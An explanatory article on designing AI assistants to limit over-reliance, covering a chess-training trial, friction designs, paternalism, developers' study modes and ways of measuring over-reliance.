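The longest trial compared students who got help only at times set by the software with students who could also get it on demand. Stefanos Poulidis and two researchers from the Turkish school experiment, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, recruited more than 200 students from chess clubs for a 12-week training programme. The app, described on the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, alerted all the students when there was an especially good move to find, without telling them what it was. After they moved, it told them whether they had found it, and if they hadn't, it showed and explained the move. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

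Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students without the button improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. Tests several weeks after the training still showed a gap, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This is the best evidence that a change in design can leave people more capable beyond a single session.

Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, so missed games probably explain less than half of the gap. These students also seem to have learned less from each game they played. They used the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The harm came mainly from requests about positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. The button did less harm to students who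 had spent more hours on chess before the study, but it harmed strong players no less than beginners.

However, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the alerts themselves helped. It also can't show that software should choose when to help, because the two types of help differed in content as well as timing. The alerts prompted students to look harder, whereas the button gave them the answer before they had tried. The benefit might come entirely from trying first. To test timing alone, researchers would have to reveal the same moves to both groups, with the software choosing when for one group and the students choosing for the other. Knowledge at Wharton suggests 30-second delays or a limit on requests, but the trial didn't test either.

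The table summarises the evidence on all four designs.

| Design | Less over-reliance during the session? | Better unaided test? | Lasting benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Yes in one experiment, not clearly in two later ones | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hints in place of answers | Mixed | Better than with a plain chatbot, no better than with books | Not tested |
| Higher price per request | Fewer requests, but possibly by chance | Faster than with cheap help, no more accurate | Not tested |
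| Alerts without an answer button | Students had no button to overuse | Yes, compared with having the button | Yes, for several weeks |

### Will people put up with it?

People tend to dislike designs that make them work, much as they dislike refusals. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that slows its assistant down may lose customers to one that doesn't. De Jong notes that employers face the same pressure, because they often measure work by speed.

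But people don't dislike all friction. Many of the chess students with the button said using it made training less rewarding, and those without it played more games. In a study at the consulting firm Accenture, Renée Richardson Gosline's team used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* reports that a medium amount of highlighting made employees examine the text more closely without slowing them down much. That could help a company avoid errors, though it doesn't show that employees became better writers.

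Liu and colleagues expect Socratic assistants, which ask guiding questions, and limits on time spent with AI to help only "at the margins", because the temptation to hand over work is always there. They call these measures "band-aids" and want developers to build assistants that support people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. They also consider it an open question whether a Socratic assistant would preserve users' persistence.

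The chess trial suggests that they may be too pessimistic about small changes. Removing one button from the training app made a large difference, even though chess programs that find excellent moves have been available for decades and any of the students could have used one instead. But these students had joined a chess club, presumably because they wanted to play chess. Someone with a compulsory essay due tomorrow has much more reason to open another assistant.

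Friction also wastes time when nobody needs to learn anything. Suppose an assistant makes an office worker wait 30 seconds before each of 20 answers a day. The waits total ten minutes a day, or about 42 hours over 250 working days. Losing that week of work might be worthwhile if it keeps up a skill the worker needs, but not if the task is turning lists into tables. An assistant that adds friction should therefore do so selectively, and it needs a way to tell which tasks matter to the user.

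### Is it paternalistic to withhold help?

Paternalism means limiting people's choices for their own good. An assistant is paternalistic if it gives an adult a hint when they asked for an answer. One argument against doing this is that people who don't want an answer can choose not to ask for one, so having the option can't hurt them.

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, use a mathematical model to show how this argument can fail. Adding an option normally can't make someone worse off, but it can if the option is tempting and self-control is costly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing an analysis unaided is worth 10 to a junior researcher because of what they learn, and that having AI do it is worth 7. Without AI, the researcher gets 10. With AI available, resisting the temptation costs 3 − 1 = 2 units of effort, say, which leaves 8. The researcher still does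 the work but is worse off than before. If resisting costs 4, the researcher gives in and gets 7. (In some versions of Fudenberg and Levine's model, AI instead leads people to learn more.)

So a limit on help can benefit the person it restricts. That doesn't mean a company should impose one, since the researcher could choose it. The main reply to the charge of paternalism is that an assistant should go by what users would endorse after thinking calmly about what they want in the long run. On this view, the assistant may withhold an answer if doing so serves the user's own aims, or give one if the user would be content to rely on the assistant for it.

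A student who wants to pass an algebra exam and asks for the answer to a practice problem would probably, on reflection, prefer a hint. One of the chess students said of the button, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." The algebra student might still want a finished bibliography without a lesson on citation format. If the student doesn't care about algebra and only wants the credit, the test gives no reason to withhold the answer. A school may still have a reason, but it would be enforcing its own standards rather than following the student's wishes.

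An expert in a hurry is usually an easier case. A programmer who has written a hundred scripts to rename files loses little by having an assistant write the next one. De Jong also warns that prompts to think harder can imply that an experienced professional isn't competent. But an expert whose job includes catching the system's errors may want to keep in practice, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. They might agree to work unaided one afternoon a month but still reject any delay during an emergency. Other people also have a stake, because a doctor's patients would suffer if the doctor's skills declined, even if the doctor didn't mind.

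Friction can be purely harmful for a disabled user. Someone with severe dyslexia may use an assistant to write letters, and someone who can't use their hands may dictate instructions to it. Like Otto's notebook, the assistant can be essential to them without weakening them. A charge for each request would cost them the most because they need the most requests. If they also want to learn algebra, they might want hints about the algebra and full help with the typing. An assistant shouldn't infer from a disability which kind of help a person wants.

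The test has two serious weaknesses. An assistant can't observe what someone would endorse on reflection, so it has to guess or ask. People's reflection is also often based on bad information, because they can easily misjudge how much they have learned, and someone who has never acquired a skill may have little idea of what they are missing.

Letting people set limits in advance would avoid much of the paternalism, because the assistant would be enforcing the user's own decision. A student could tell it to give only hints for mathematics until the exam, and make the setting awkward to reverse. This wouldn't help people who don't see a problem, but it might have helped the chess students, who kept pressing the button even though they knew it was bad for them.

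### What developers' rules and study modes do

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's rules for its assistant, Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should treat users as adults "capable of determining what is good for them", and that being helpful means caring about users' "deep interests and intentions", not just pleasing them. The January 2026 version accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as that of someone who wants a piece of code but not a lesson in writing it. It treats users differently if they have said they want to improve their own abilities.

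OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets rules for its models, has included a rule since October 2025 against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That rule is about companionship, so a model could follow it and still do all of a student's homework.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a separate mode for students. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks guiding questions and gives hints instead of going straight to the answer. Anthropic introduced a similar learning mode for universities in April 2025 and later offered it to other users. Students can turn these modes off, which respects their choice but may weaken the protection. The chess button was also optional, and students used it more and more.

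The closest independent test is still the Turkish experiment with the hint-giving tutor, but those students couldn't switch to direct answers during the lesson. A realistic trial of a study mode would let students leave it, record how often they did, and then test everyone unaided. Testing only those who stayed would mostly measure the effect on well-motivated students.

### Measuring over-reliance

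Developers can't tell whether these designs work unless they can measure over-reliance outside the laboratory. Older measures compare a person's answer before and after advice. One of them, the weight of advice, is

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a flat rents for €900 a month, an assistant estimates €1,300, and the person settles on €1,200. The person moved €300 of the €400 gap towards the assistant's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Whether that was over-reliance depends on the true rent. If it is €1,250, the person was right to move so far, but if it is €950, they would have done better to keep their own guess.

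*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that such measures don't suit chatbots. A long conversation may have no first answer to compare with the last, an essay can be partly right, and career advice may have no correct answer. The paper proposes measuring how much of the assistant's text remains in the user's final draft, whether early suggestions steer later decisions, and how often users open sources. Researchers could also plant errors and compare how often people rely on the assistant with how often it is right.

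For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its results, sometimes days or weeks later. Someone who relied on the assistant and didn't achieve what they wanted would count as over-reliant. This test is practical, but it can misjudge people who reasonably followed sound advice that turned out badly. It can also miss over-reliance, and that error matters more for independent thinking. A student who wants a good homework mark and gets full marks by copying the assistant's answers would count as relying appropriately.

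Ibrahim and colleagues treat the loss of skills as a result of long-term dependence and mention that researchers can also measure learning, but none of the main metrics they propose is an unaided test. A developer could add one by inviting users who want to keep a skill to do a short task without the assistant every few weeks and showing them how their results change. This would help users decide which kinds of reliance they endorse.
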